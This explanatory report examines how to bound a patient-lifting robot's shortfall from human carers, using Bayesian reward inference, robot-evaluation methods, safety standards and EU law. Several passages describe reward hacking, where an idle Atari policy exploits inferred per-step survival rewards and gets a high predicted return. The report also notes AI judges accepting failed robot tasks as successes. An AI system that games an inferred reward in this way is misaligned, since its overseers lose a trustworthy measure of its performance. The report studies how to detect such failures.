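Brown and Niekum's bound is quick to compute on a small grid but slow in a large task, because the sampler has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it tries. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) estimate that a single sample takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a video game where the software's only input is images. At that rate, the 10,000 steps that Brown and Niekum ran on their grids would take over 11 years. A lifting robot that relies on camera images of the patient would have the same problem.

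### Rankings instead of planning

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid the planning by asking for different evidence. In their method, Bayesian REX (short for Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), somebody ranks recordings from worse to better, and the software looks for rewards under which the better recordings have higher returns. If Φᵢ and Φⱼ are the feature totals of two recordings and w is a set of weights, then

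P(j ranked above i) = exp(βw·Φⱼ) / (exp(βw·Φᵢ) + exp(βw·Φⱼ)).

In the earlier example of a fast and a slow lift, a carer with 0.9 of the weight on jolting would rank the slow lift higher with probability 0.924. The softmax model gives the same probability that this carer would choose the slow lift. The results match because the carer had only two options and each was a complete lift. In a longer task, the ranking formula still uses only the totals of existing recordings, while the softmax model also requires the value of actions that nobody recorded, which takes planning to work out.

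In the 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues applied the method to five Atari games:

1. They took 12 recordings of each game and ranked every pair, which gave 66 comparisons.
2. They trained a neural network to condense four successive frames into 64 numbers. Its training tasks were to predict the player's action, predict what comes next, estimate the time between two frames, reconstruct the image, and tell better recordings from worse ones.
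3. They froze the network, treated the 64 numbers as features, and added them up over each recording.
4. They sampled the 64 weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using the ranking formula.
5. They ran the policy under test 100 times, averaged its feature totals, and calculated its return under every sampled set of weights.
6. They sorted these returns and reported the one at the 5% point.

The fourth step produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to train the network. Scoring the recordings with each new set of weights takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

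The result is a lower bound on the policy's return, whereas Brown and Niekum's original algorithm gives an upper bound on its loss. To calculate the loss, a tester would need the value of the best policy under each reward, which would bring back the planning problem. An alternative that needs less computation is to subtract the policy's return from that of one of the carer's recorded lifts under each sampled reward. This would show how far the robot falls short of the carer, but not of the best possible lift.

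### A policy that does nothing

To test the bounds, the researchers saved four versions of a game-playing program at successive stages of its training on the real score. They also tested a policy that does nothing. In the shooting game Beam Rider, this idle policy survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps.

| Beam Rider policy | Predicted average return | Lower bound | Real score |
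| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (least trained) | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 |
| D (most trained) | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

The bounds rank all five policies correctly. The average return ranks the idle policy first, because many of the inferred reward functions give a small reward for every step survived. Exploiting a flaw in a reward function like this is called *reward hacking*.

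However, the idle policy's bound is so low partly because its run is 34 times as long as D's. A small uncertainty about the reward per step adds up to a large one over 100,000 steps. The bound can therefore be low for a policy that is unlike the recordings, whether or not the policy is bad. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, while the best recording scored 32. The trained policy's bound was −370.2, the lowest of all the policies tested, while a policy that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0.

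In the submarine game Seaquest, the bound failed to detect the idle policy, which had a bound of 842.5, while none of the four trained policies had one above 25.4. An ensemble of five separately trained reward networks did detect it, but the ensemble rated D below A in Beam Rider.

In Seaquest, the researchers corrected the idle policy's bound by adding one recording of idle play and ranking it last, which lowered the bound to −578.2. In Breakout, adding one run of each misjudged policy corrected both bounds. A ward could likewise ask the carer to rank a recording of the factory robot lifting a mannequin. Once the carer has judged that lift, the bound adds little information about it, but it is more useful for starting positions the carer has not seen.

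Comparing runs of equal length also helps. In Space Invaders, a human player who hid and never fired had a higher bound than one who scored 315 points, because hiding kept the player alive longer. When the researchers used only the first 600 steps of each run, the three highest scorers had the three highest bounds.

Comparing policies over the same number of steps was not enough in Beam Rider. Over 2,000 steps, a policy trained on the inferred reward had a higher bound than one trained on the real score (38.1 versus 19.5) but scored lower (649 versus 2,135). This resembles the earlier problem with repaired policies, where the tester judges a policy by the same inferred standard that the software optimised it against.

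### What rankings and learned features give up

Bayesian REX needs bad examples as well as good ones. On random 6 by 6 grids, it did about as well with ten ranked runs of random movement as standard Bayesian IRL did with ten optimal demonstrations, with average losses of 0.019 and 0.020. Standard Bayesian IRL did better when both methods had only optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX had to treat random runs as the worse examples. With 30 demonstrations, the loss was 0.006 for standard Bayesian IRL and 0.034 for Bayesian REX. A ward that has recorded only good lifts should therefore prefer the standard method whenever it has enough computing power.

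Rankings may be easier to collect than demonstrations. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (2024) cites evidence that untrained people can judge surgical skill quickly and accurately from recordings. But the Atari rankings came from the real game score, so they contained no mistakes. People ranking lifts on video would make mistakes, particularly about pressure, which they cannot see.

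Camera images don't show pressure. Learning features from images saves people the work of choosing them, but the learned features may not capture the harm that matters. In Space Invaders, the network's reconstructed images tended to leave out the player's ship, although Brown and colleagues think the features probably still contained that information. Learned features also have no names, so staff who could rule out a positive weight on pressure have no basis for ruling one out on feature 37 of 64.

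Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior quickly enough, and the rankings are accurate. They leave detecting when a relevant feature is missing to future work.

### Working backwards from action values

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, uses ordinary demonstrations and still avoids repeated planning. It starts from Q\*(s, a), the action values that the softmax model uses. Getting from a reward to Q\* requires planning, but getting from Q\* to the reward takes one subtraction:

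R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ × (the average, over possible next states s′, of the highest Q\* in s′).

If an action has a value of −2, the best action in the next state has a value of −1, and γ is 0.9, the reward is −2 + 0.9 = −1.1.

Q\* is unknown, so a neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each action's value, and the correlations between these values. Training adjusts the network until the expert's actions are probable under the softmax model and the implied rewards are reasonably close to the prior.

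The correlations strongly affect how much the reward varies. If both values in the example have a standard deviation of 1, the reward's standard deviation is 1.35 when they vary independently and 0.1 when they always rise and fall together.

Two earlier methods also worked backwards from action values. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples the values by Markov chain Monte Carlo. On a grid with nine states, its samples did not differ significantly from those of the standard sampler, but it is too slow for large tasks. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, is fast, but its posterior is too narrow. In its original form, it also learns nothing about the rewards of states the expert never visited. On the same grid, its reward estimate for an obstacle that the expert had avoided was no lower than for most other cells. This is a serious fault in a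 safety test, because a careful expert avoids the most harmful states.

### How accurate the approximation is

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk and AVRIL on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it for 90.1% of states, ValueWalk's for 88.8% and AVRIL's for 52.1%.

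This result is good but easy to get, because the true rewards came from essentially the same distribution as the prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have scored about 90%. Better evidence is that QVIRL's posterior was an average distance of 0.49 from ValueWalk's, compared with 1.70 for AVRIL's.

QVIRL is less accurate in the tail, which a tester uses to find the value at risk. The researchers used each posterior to plan two policies, one for the best average return and a cautious one for the best average return over the worst 10% of rewards. They then scored all the policies with ValueWalk's posterior. On their scale, 0 is the return of random movement under the true reward, and 100 is the return of the best policy under that reward.

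| Policy | Average return | Average over the worst 10% of rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ValueWalk, best average | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, best average | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best under the true reward | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution lowered the score of QVIRL's policy by 17 points on average and raised it by less than one point in the worst 10% of cases, a gain well within the margin of error.

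Judging by the last row, a test based on the tail would probably fail a flawless robot after so few demonstrations. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the truly best policy crosses many of the others, where the posterior still allows for very bad rewards.

### From learning a policy to testing one

The experiments on larger tasks measure how well QVIRL learns. In Highway, a simulated drive through traffic, QVIRL matched the expert with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs, though all of them matched the expert by three demonstrations. On Atari, it learned from 20 recordings of a trained program and scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no distribution over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740. Both differences are within the margin of error, so estimating uncertainty reduced QVIRL's performance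 little or not at all. QVIRL also gave the expert's unseen actions a higher probability than IQ-Learn did. These tasks have no exact posterior to compare against, so nobody knows whether QVIRL's intervals are as accurate there as on the grids.

What carries over to testing is the posterior and the evidence for its accuracy on grids. Bajgar and colleagues do not report a bound for a given policy, but a tester could calculate one from the distribution over Q\*. The policy loss equals the expected discounted sum of how far each of the robot's actions falls short of the best one available:

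loss(π, R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ (highest Q\* in sₜ − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)), where the sum runs over the steps t of the robot's run.

If the robot's first action is the best available, its second falls short by 0.5, and its third falls short by 0.2, then the loss over those three steps is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.612. A tester could draw many versions of Q\* from the network, average this sum over the robot's runs for each version, and sort the losses as before. This requires no planning. But the network would have to be accurate wherever the robot goes, and its weakness in the tail could make the bound too low.

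The closest experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. The researchers used QVIRL to find starting states with a high value at risk and asked the expert for demonstrations from those states. The learned policy improved much faster than it did with demonstrations from randomly chosen states. This shows that the values at risk were useful for choosing demonstrations, but not that they were high enough to cover the true loss.

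### Auditing language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to infer what a language model is optimising. They pair answers from a model trained to be less toxic with answers from the original model, and infer a distribution over rewards that explains the difference. When they planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, ranking outputs by uncertainty about the reward placed an affected output above a clean one 86–88% of the time. Ranking by a toxicity score based on the output alone did so 55–58% of the time, little better than guessing. The largest model they audited had 8 billion parameters.

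### Evidence from physical robots

A small search of research preprints found no bound of this kind that anyone had checked against a physical robot's runs, though a wider search might find one. The nearest case is a table-setting task in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where Brown and colleagues taught a robot arm to put a vase in the middle of a table and a spoon in a bowl. The reward depended on the item's distance from each object and from fixed points on the table. For every sampled reward, the software found the best place for the item and measured the distance from there to the place the robot would choose. The 95% value at risk of that distance served as the bound.

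The researchers checked the bound in 100 simulated trials, with invented rewards and computer-generated demonstrations. On average, the bound stayed above the robot's largest placement error and became tighter with more demonstrations. They then ran the learned reward on the real arm in various table layouts, but did not compare the bound with the arm's actual placements. The task is also much simpler than a lift, since the robot chooses a single position and the bound covers only the error in that choice.

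Other researchers bound the performance of physical robots without inferring a reward. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) calculates bounds from repeated real-world runs, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real runs with many simulated ones. Both require a way to score each run, and the ward turned to demonstrations because it had no way to do this.

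## Using the comparison before a robot works near people

No hospital has an established routine for testing a lifting robot against the hospital's own carers, and nobody seems to have checked the bound against a physical robot's runs. A workable routine would have six steps. Clinicians should make most of the decisions, because the software's calculations depend on what they choose to measure and tolerate.

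### Six steps for the lifting robot

Clinicians first list the ways a lift can hurt these patients, and an engineer looks for a sensor reading that captures each one. These readings become the features. If the robot can't measure a harm, such as spinal twisting, staff should write that gap next to the final result instead of dropping the harm. They can look for other gaps by showing clinicians pairs of recorded lifts with nearly equal feature totals. If the clinicians consistently prefer one lift in a pair, they are reacting to something the features don't measure.

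An experienced carer then demonstrates lifts on a mannequin by guiding the robot's arms, with the bed at several heights and the mannequin in several positions. The carer can stop at any point. The carer may handle a mannequin more roughly than a patient, or more carefully than usual because of the camera. A few lifts with a healthy volunteer, who can say what hurts, would help show whether either happens, but the hospital's ethics committee decides whether any demonstrations with people are justified. Staff should keep the bad lifts as well as the good ones, and set some recordings aside in case the policy needs repair.

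Before anyone calculates the robot's score, the clinicians and the hospital's safety officer set the tolerable loss, the required probability and the maximum number of demonstrations. They also set the prior and the range for β, the rationality parameter. If they wait until they have seen the score, they may adjust these choices until an expensive robot passes.

The tolerable loss is the hardest of these to choose. One way to set it is to have carers perform some lifts they consider just acceptable and some they consider just unacceptable. The engineer then calculates the bound for each lift. If the acceptable lifts score between 0.10 and 0.22 and the unacceptable ones between 0.35 and 0.52, a limit of 0.3 separates them. If the two groups overlap, no limit will separate them, and the team has to revise the features or collect more demonstrations.

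Someone independent of the manufacturer should calculate the robot's bound for every value of β in the agreed range, starting the sampler from several points, and use the highest result. The tester should also have the robot lift a mannequin and compare the measured pressures with the model's predictions. If they differ much, the model needs correcting before anyone relies on the bound.

When the robot fails the test, carers and engineers look at the reward functions under which it does worst and watch simulations of the lifts concerned. They may conclude that the policy is bad, that there are too few demonstrations, or that no carer would have such a reward function. The last conclusion can be true, but a team that wants the robot could use it to explain away any failure. A clinician who doesn't know which reward functions made the robot fail should therefore judge which ones are plausible.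 If the policy needs repair, the manufacturer changes it and the tester checks the new version on the recordings that staff set aside.

The last step is to repeat the test for each new patient group, because both the carer's priorities and the patient's reactions may change. A doctor decides which group a patient belongs to. A patient with a back injury and a sore shoulder belongs to two groups and may need a lift that neither group's recordings contain. Carers should do that lift themselves until the robot has been tested on it separately. As with repeated repairs, each extra test adds another chance of a false pass.

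Passing the comparison justifies moving the robot to the next stage of testing. It might lift a mannequin repeatedly, then volunteers, and only then lift patients with a carer ready to take over.

### Trials, simulations and sealed policies

The later stages produce different kinds of evidence from the comparison with a carer. The table shows what each kind can establish that the comparison can't, and what the comparison adds.

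| Evidence | What it can establish | What the comparison with a carer adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated real trials | How often the physical robot fails | A standard for judging lifts when nobody has defined failure |
| Real trials combined with simulation | The same, with fewer real lifts | The same |
| Certificates from many black-box runs | How often runs fail when sensors and motors are inaccurate | Trade-offs that staff could not put into numbers |
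| Limits on force and speed | That contact stays below a fixed level, whatever the policy does | Whether a lift within the limits suits this patient |

Real trials don't require a theory about what the carer wants, but they do require a definition of failure and many lifts. After N lifts without a failure, staff can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is 9.5% for 30 lifts. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, most studies of robot policies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials. A robot could complete that many lifts without a failure and still drop one patient in 15 on average.

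The method in that paper reduces the number of real trials by using a simulator and correcting its errors. Each real trial has a simulated twin with the same objects and starting position, and the estimate is

average of many simulated trials + (average of the real trials − average of their simulated twins).

Suppose 30 real lifts score 0.80 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same 30 lifts score 0.90 in simulation. If 1,000 further simulated lifts average 0.88, subtracting the 0.10 difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.78. The estimate is more precise when the simulator's errors are consistent. If the simulator always scores a lift 0.10 too high, 30 pairs are enough to correct it. If it scores most lifts accurately but a few very inaccurately, 30 pairs may miss those few, and the simulator hardly helps. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials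 needed by 20–25%. At that rate, a ward that would otherwise need 100 real lifts would still need at least 75.

A manufacturer may refuse to disclose how its policy works. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such a policy by sending it descriptions of situations and recording the actions it returns. A run counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. Counting missed goals prevents a policy that gives up immediately from looking safe. The tester runs the policy many times in a simulator, adds errors to what the robot senses and how it moves, and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate for each level of error. At 95% confidence, that limit is below 5% after 59 runs without a failure and 6.2% after two failures in 100 runs.

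The client has to define both the goal and the safety cost. That may be reasonable for telecommunications equipment, one of the examples in *CORE-RL*, but the ward has no such definitions. It could score the runs with rewards inferred from the carer, but then any error in those rewards would also affect the certificate. The limit also applies only to the simulator, so 10,000 successful runs with a simulated patient who never tenses up don't show what happens when a real patient does.

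Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, use a physics simulator to check a planned movement just before the robot carries it out. In their simulated example, two robot arms pass each other a box whose weight and slipperiness are unknown. The software simulates the whole movement once, using the best estimates of both. It then finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit, and recalculates only those moments for 2,304 combinations of weight and friction. For a robot that lifts patients, the patient's weight and clothing are uncertain in the same way.

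The paper's safety score is an average over the combinations, so a few very dangerous ones can have little effect on it when most are safe, just as rare drops can have little effect on a policy loss. The method also needs a safe alternative for when a plan fails the check, which is outside the paper's scope. The arms can leave a box on a table, but a safe alternative is much harder to find when a patient is halfway out of bed.

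### Limits on force and speed

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, limits the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition distinguishes between clamping a body part and pushing one that can move away. Robots also need a reduced-speed function that keeps them to 250 millimetres per second or less. A reliable safety system can enforce such limits even if the policy outputs an action that would exceed them. Comparing the policy with an expert can't enforce them, because a low policy loss indicates what the robot will probably do but doesn't prevent it from doing something else.

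These limits mainly concern accidental contact, such as when a worker reaches into the robot's path. When a robot lifts a patient, the contact is intentional, and holding a 70 kg patient takes about 690 newtons of upward force. A lift can stay within the pressure limits and still bend an injured spine. The carer's demonstrations can help identify such a lift if bending is one of the features.

Some safety software has a similar difficulty with lifting. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) describes a layer that allows an arm to move only if it could stop before a person came within its reach. A lifting robot that followed this rule would never touch a patient. Other systems keep a braking manoeuvre ready in case no safe plan is available. Braking works for a vehicle on an empty road, but during a lift it may leave the patient hanging in the air.

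### Cheap checks and credible ones

Wan and colleagues survey about 150 methods for judging what a robot does. They compare the methods on availability (how early and often they give a verdict, and how few resources they need) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task). Across four groups of methods, credibility falls as availability rises.

| Who or what judges | Availability | Main limit on credibility |
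| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | Slow and expensive | People can be inconsistent |
| A written rule or a proof | Cheap to repeat if the robot's state is known | The rule and the model of the robot must be right |
| A trained neural network | Cheap and frequent | It may fail on unfamiliar cases |
| The robot's own model | Almost free | A high score may mean only that the behaviour is familiar |

This comparison is qualitative, and the survey doesn't calculate a correlation. Rules and proofs are a partial exception to the pattern, because they are easy to repeat and give the strongest guarantees in the survey when their assumptions hold. The trend still makes sense, because a person who watches the lift can notice a grimace that nobody thought to measure, while a robot that monitors its own confidence may assign high confidence to a mistake.

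The comparison with a carer combines several of these ways of judging a robot. The carer demonstrates the lift and a statistical model scores the robot against that demonstration, so the software can score a second robot without another lift by the carer. By the survey's reasoning, this calculation leaves out part of human judgement. Asking the carer to watch the robot lift a mannequin would be slower, but it would restore that part.

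Wan and colleagues also find that papers usually report how often an automatic judge agrees with human labels, but much less often report how reliable those labels are. In one case in the survey, an automatic judge was eight percentage points less accurate on artificially generated videos of robots than on real recordings. Similarly, a ward that validates its bound on mannequin lifts shouldn't assume that the bound is equally accurate for patients.

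*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) outlines a test in which several auditors watch short stretches of the robot's behaviour and mark each one as acceptable or not. A sheet supplied with the robot lists the share of acceptable stretches for each task. Bharadhwaj presents this only as a starting point. The share has the same weakness as action agreement, because dropping a single patient barely lowers it. A ward could use the same markings but fail the robot for any stretch in which a patient might be injured.

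### What standards and the law require

From 20 January 2027, new machines in the EU have to meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. A hospital's lifting robot may also have to meet the separate requirements of medical-device law.

The regulation requires manufacturers to identify a machine's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be, and remove or reduce the risks. A policy loss of 0.3 doesn't measure either the likelihood or the severity of an injury. The regulation also sets specific requirements for lifting. For example, a motorised lift with a maximum load of 150 kg normally has to carry 165 kg in motion and withstand 187.5 kg at rest. The load must not fall if the power fails, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. A machine that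 lifts people must not endanger them by accelerating or braking, or tilt so far that they could fall out. The regulation calls the part that holds people a "carrier", which fits the seat of a hoist better than a pair of robot arms.

Two of the rules on control systems affect the ward's procedure. The control system must prevent operators from changing its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, which is another reason to leave repairs to the manufacturer. If the robot continues to learn after it is sold, it must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The regulation also requires a special assessment procedure for self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A factory policy that never changes may not count as such a system.

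A comparison with an expert is optional under the requirements for control systems, contact with people, lifting and technical documentation. The manufacturer's technical file must include test results and, where appropriate for autonomous machines, a description of how the manufacturer tested and validated the system. A comparison with carers could go into that file as supporting evidence, but it would not replace the risk assessment.

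According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements, which could give more detail on how to validate a learned policy.

Standards give the technical detail for these general duties. In September 2026 the EU recognised the European versions of ISO 10218 under the old directive, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements they cover. IBF Solutions' account of the new edition describes safety functions, speeds and contact limits but no comparison with a skilled worker. The standard is also written for industrial robots, so a hospital can at most take ideas from it.

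ISO 13482 seems like a better fit, since it covers service robots and their physical contact with people. In June 2026, ISO listed a second edition in the approval phase, which will replace the 2014 edition. But its summary excludes medical applications, so a robot that lifts patients in a hospital may fall outside it. The summary also doesn't mention comparing a robot with an expert.

### The careful driver

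Regulators have accepted a comparison with people in a closely related field, automated driving. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted draft rules that require an automated vehicle to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News (2026) reported the adoption of the final rules in June and described the standard as matching or exceeding a competent human driver.

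The rules come in two forms. The first, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as UN Regulation No. 185, sets conditions for approving cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The second is a global technical regulation, which each participating country puts into effect through its own rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). So adoption in June doesn't mean that every country already applies the standard.

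The UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles rely less on strict pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained this at a UN session in March 2026, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer therefore can't meet the rules by passing one fixed test. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists simulation, test tracks and real-world tests as sources of evidence.

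The guidance for UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, describes a reference driver using a few numbers. When another car cuts in, this simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes hard. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres before the brakes come on. The automated system must avoid any collision that the simulated driver would avoid, and the guidance treats the rest as unpreventable.

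Inverse reinforcement learning would instead use recordings of a driver to infer how much that driver cares about speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The simulated driver has no such preferences to infer, because experts chose its reaction times in advance and everyone already agrees that a collision is bad. The required standard also differs, since a vehicle only has to do as well as the reference driver. Under a similar "competent carer" standard, a robot as clumsy as the reference carer could pass despite a positive policy loss.

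A ward could use the driver approach for harms that staff can name. It could count how often competent carers and the robot let a mannequin slip, and require the robot to do no worse. This would avoid assumptions about β or what carers want. But if slips are rare, the test would need a great many lifts, and it wouldn't help staff decide how to trade a little more pressure against a shorter lift. Comparing policy losses is more useful for that kind of question.

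### One robot for many tasks

So far the robot has had one job, but many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. The same policy might lift a patient, fetch a glass of water and change the sheets. Comparing it with an expert is much harder, first because the comparison needs many more demonstrations. With 20 tasks, 10 patient groups and 5 kinds of room, there are 1,000 combinations, and five demonstrations of each would require 5,000 recordings. A carer can provide only a small fraction of those.

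The choice of features is an even bigger problem. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety often depends on what objects are and who is using them. Handing a whole blueberry to a one-year-old is dangerous, however gently the robot does it. On a hospital ward, a robot could bring a glass of water to a patient who has to fast before surgery, and its force, speed and time would all look fine. To detect the mistake, the tester would need a feature for whether the patient may drink, and the state would have to include the medical record. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such rules in advance.

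Demonstrations can't easily fill the gap. Carers almost never give water to a fasting patient, but, as with the unused hoist, the recordings don't show whether they withheld it deliberately. Sinha and colleagues note that current robot datasets consist mainly of successful expert behaviour, and that recording dangerous situations could put people at risk. Using a mannequin removes that risk, but staff can only stage the dangers they think of.

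Task success is a poor substitute for a safety test here. Wan and colleagues report that benchmarks measuring safety separately from task completion agree that policies which complete more tasks are not safer. Replacing the carer with another AI model as judge would also be risky. The survey cites an experiment in which leading models made serious errors on robot tasks that people judge easily, and in one case accepted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Software that detects failures from a policy's internal signals can limit false alarms on tasks like those used to calibrate it, but that limit can fail on new tasks.

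The same policy may also move the robot differently depending on how an instruction is worded, such as "Lift her gently" or "get her up, the ambulance is waiting". A nurse could reasonably say either, so the tester has to include the wording in the state and try many versions of it. Sinha and colleagues also describe a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes them in its grip, which is another reason to test a robot's movements rather than its stated intentions.

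For now, the most practical approach is to treat a general-purpose robot as a set of single-purpose ones. The hospital would allow the robot to perform only tasks the hospital has tested, each with its own list of features, demonstrations and pass mark. A sheet like Bharadhwaj's could record the tested tasks and patient groups. If somebody asks for anything else, the robot should decline and call a person.

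Software outside the policy has to restrict the robot to tested tasks, since the policy might misinterpret a request and start an untested one. The earlier results also may no longer hold after an update. One network controls all the tasks, so training it to change sheets more neatly could alter how it lifts. The carer wouldn't have to repeat the demonstrations, but the tester would have to recalculate the bound for every approved task and watch the updated robot lift a mannequin again.
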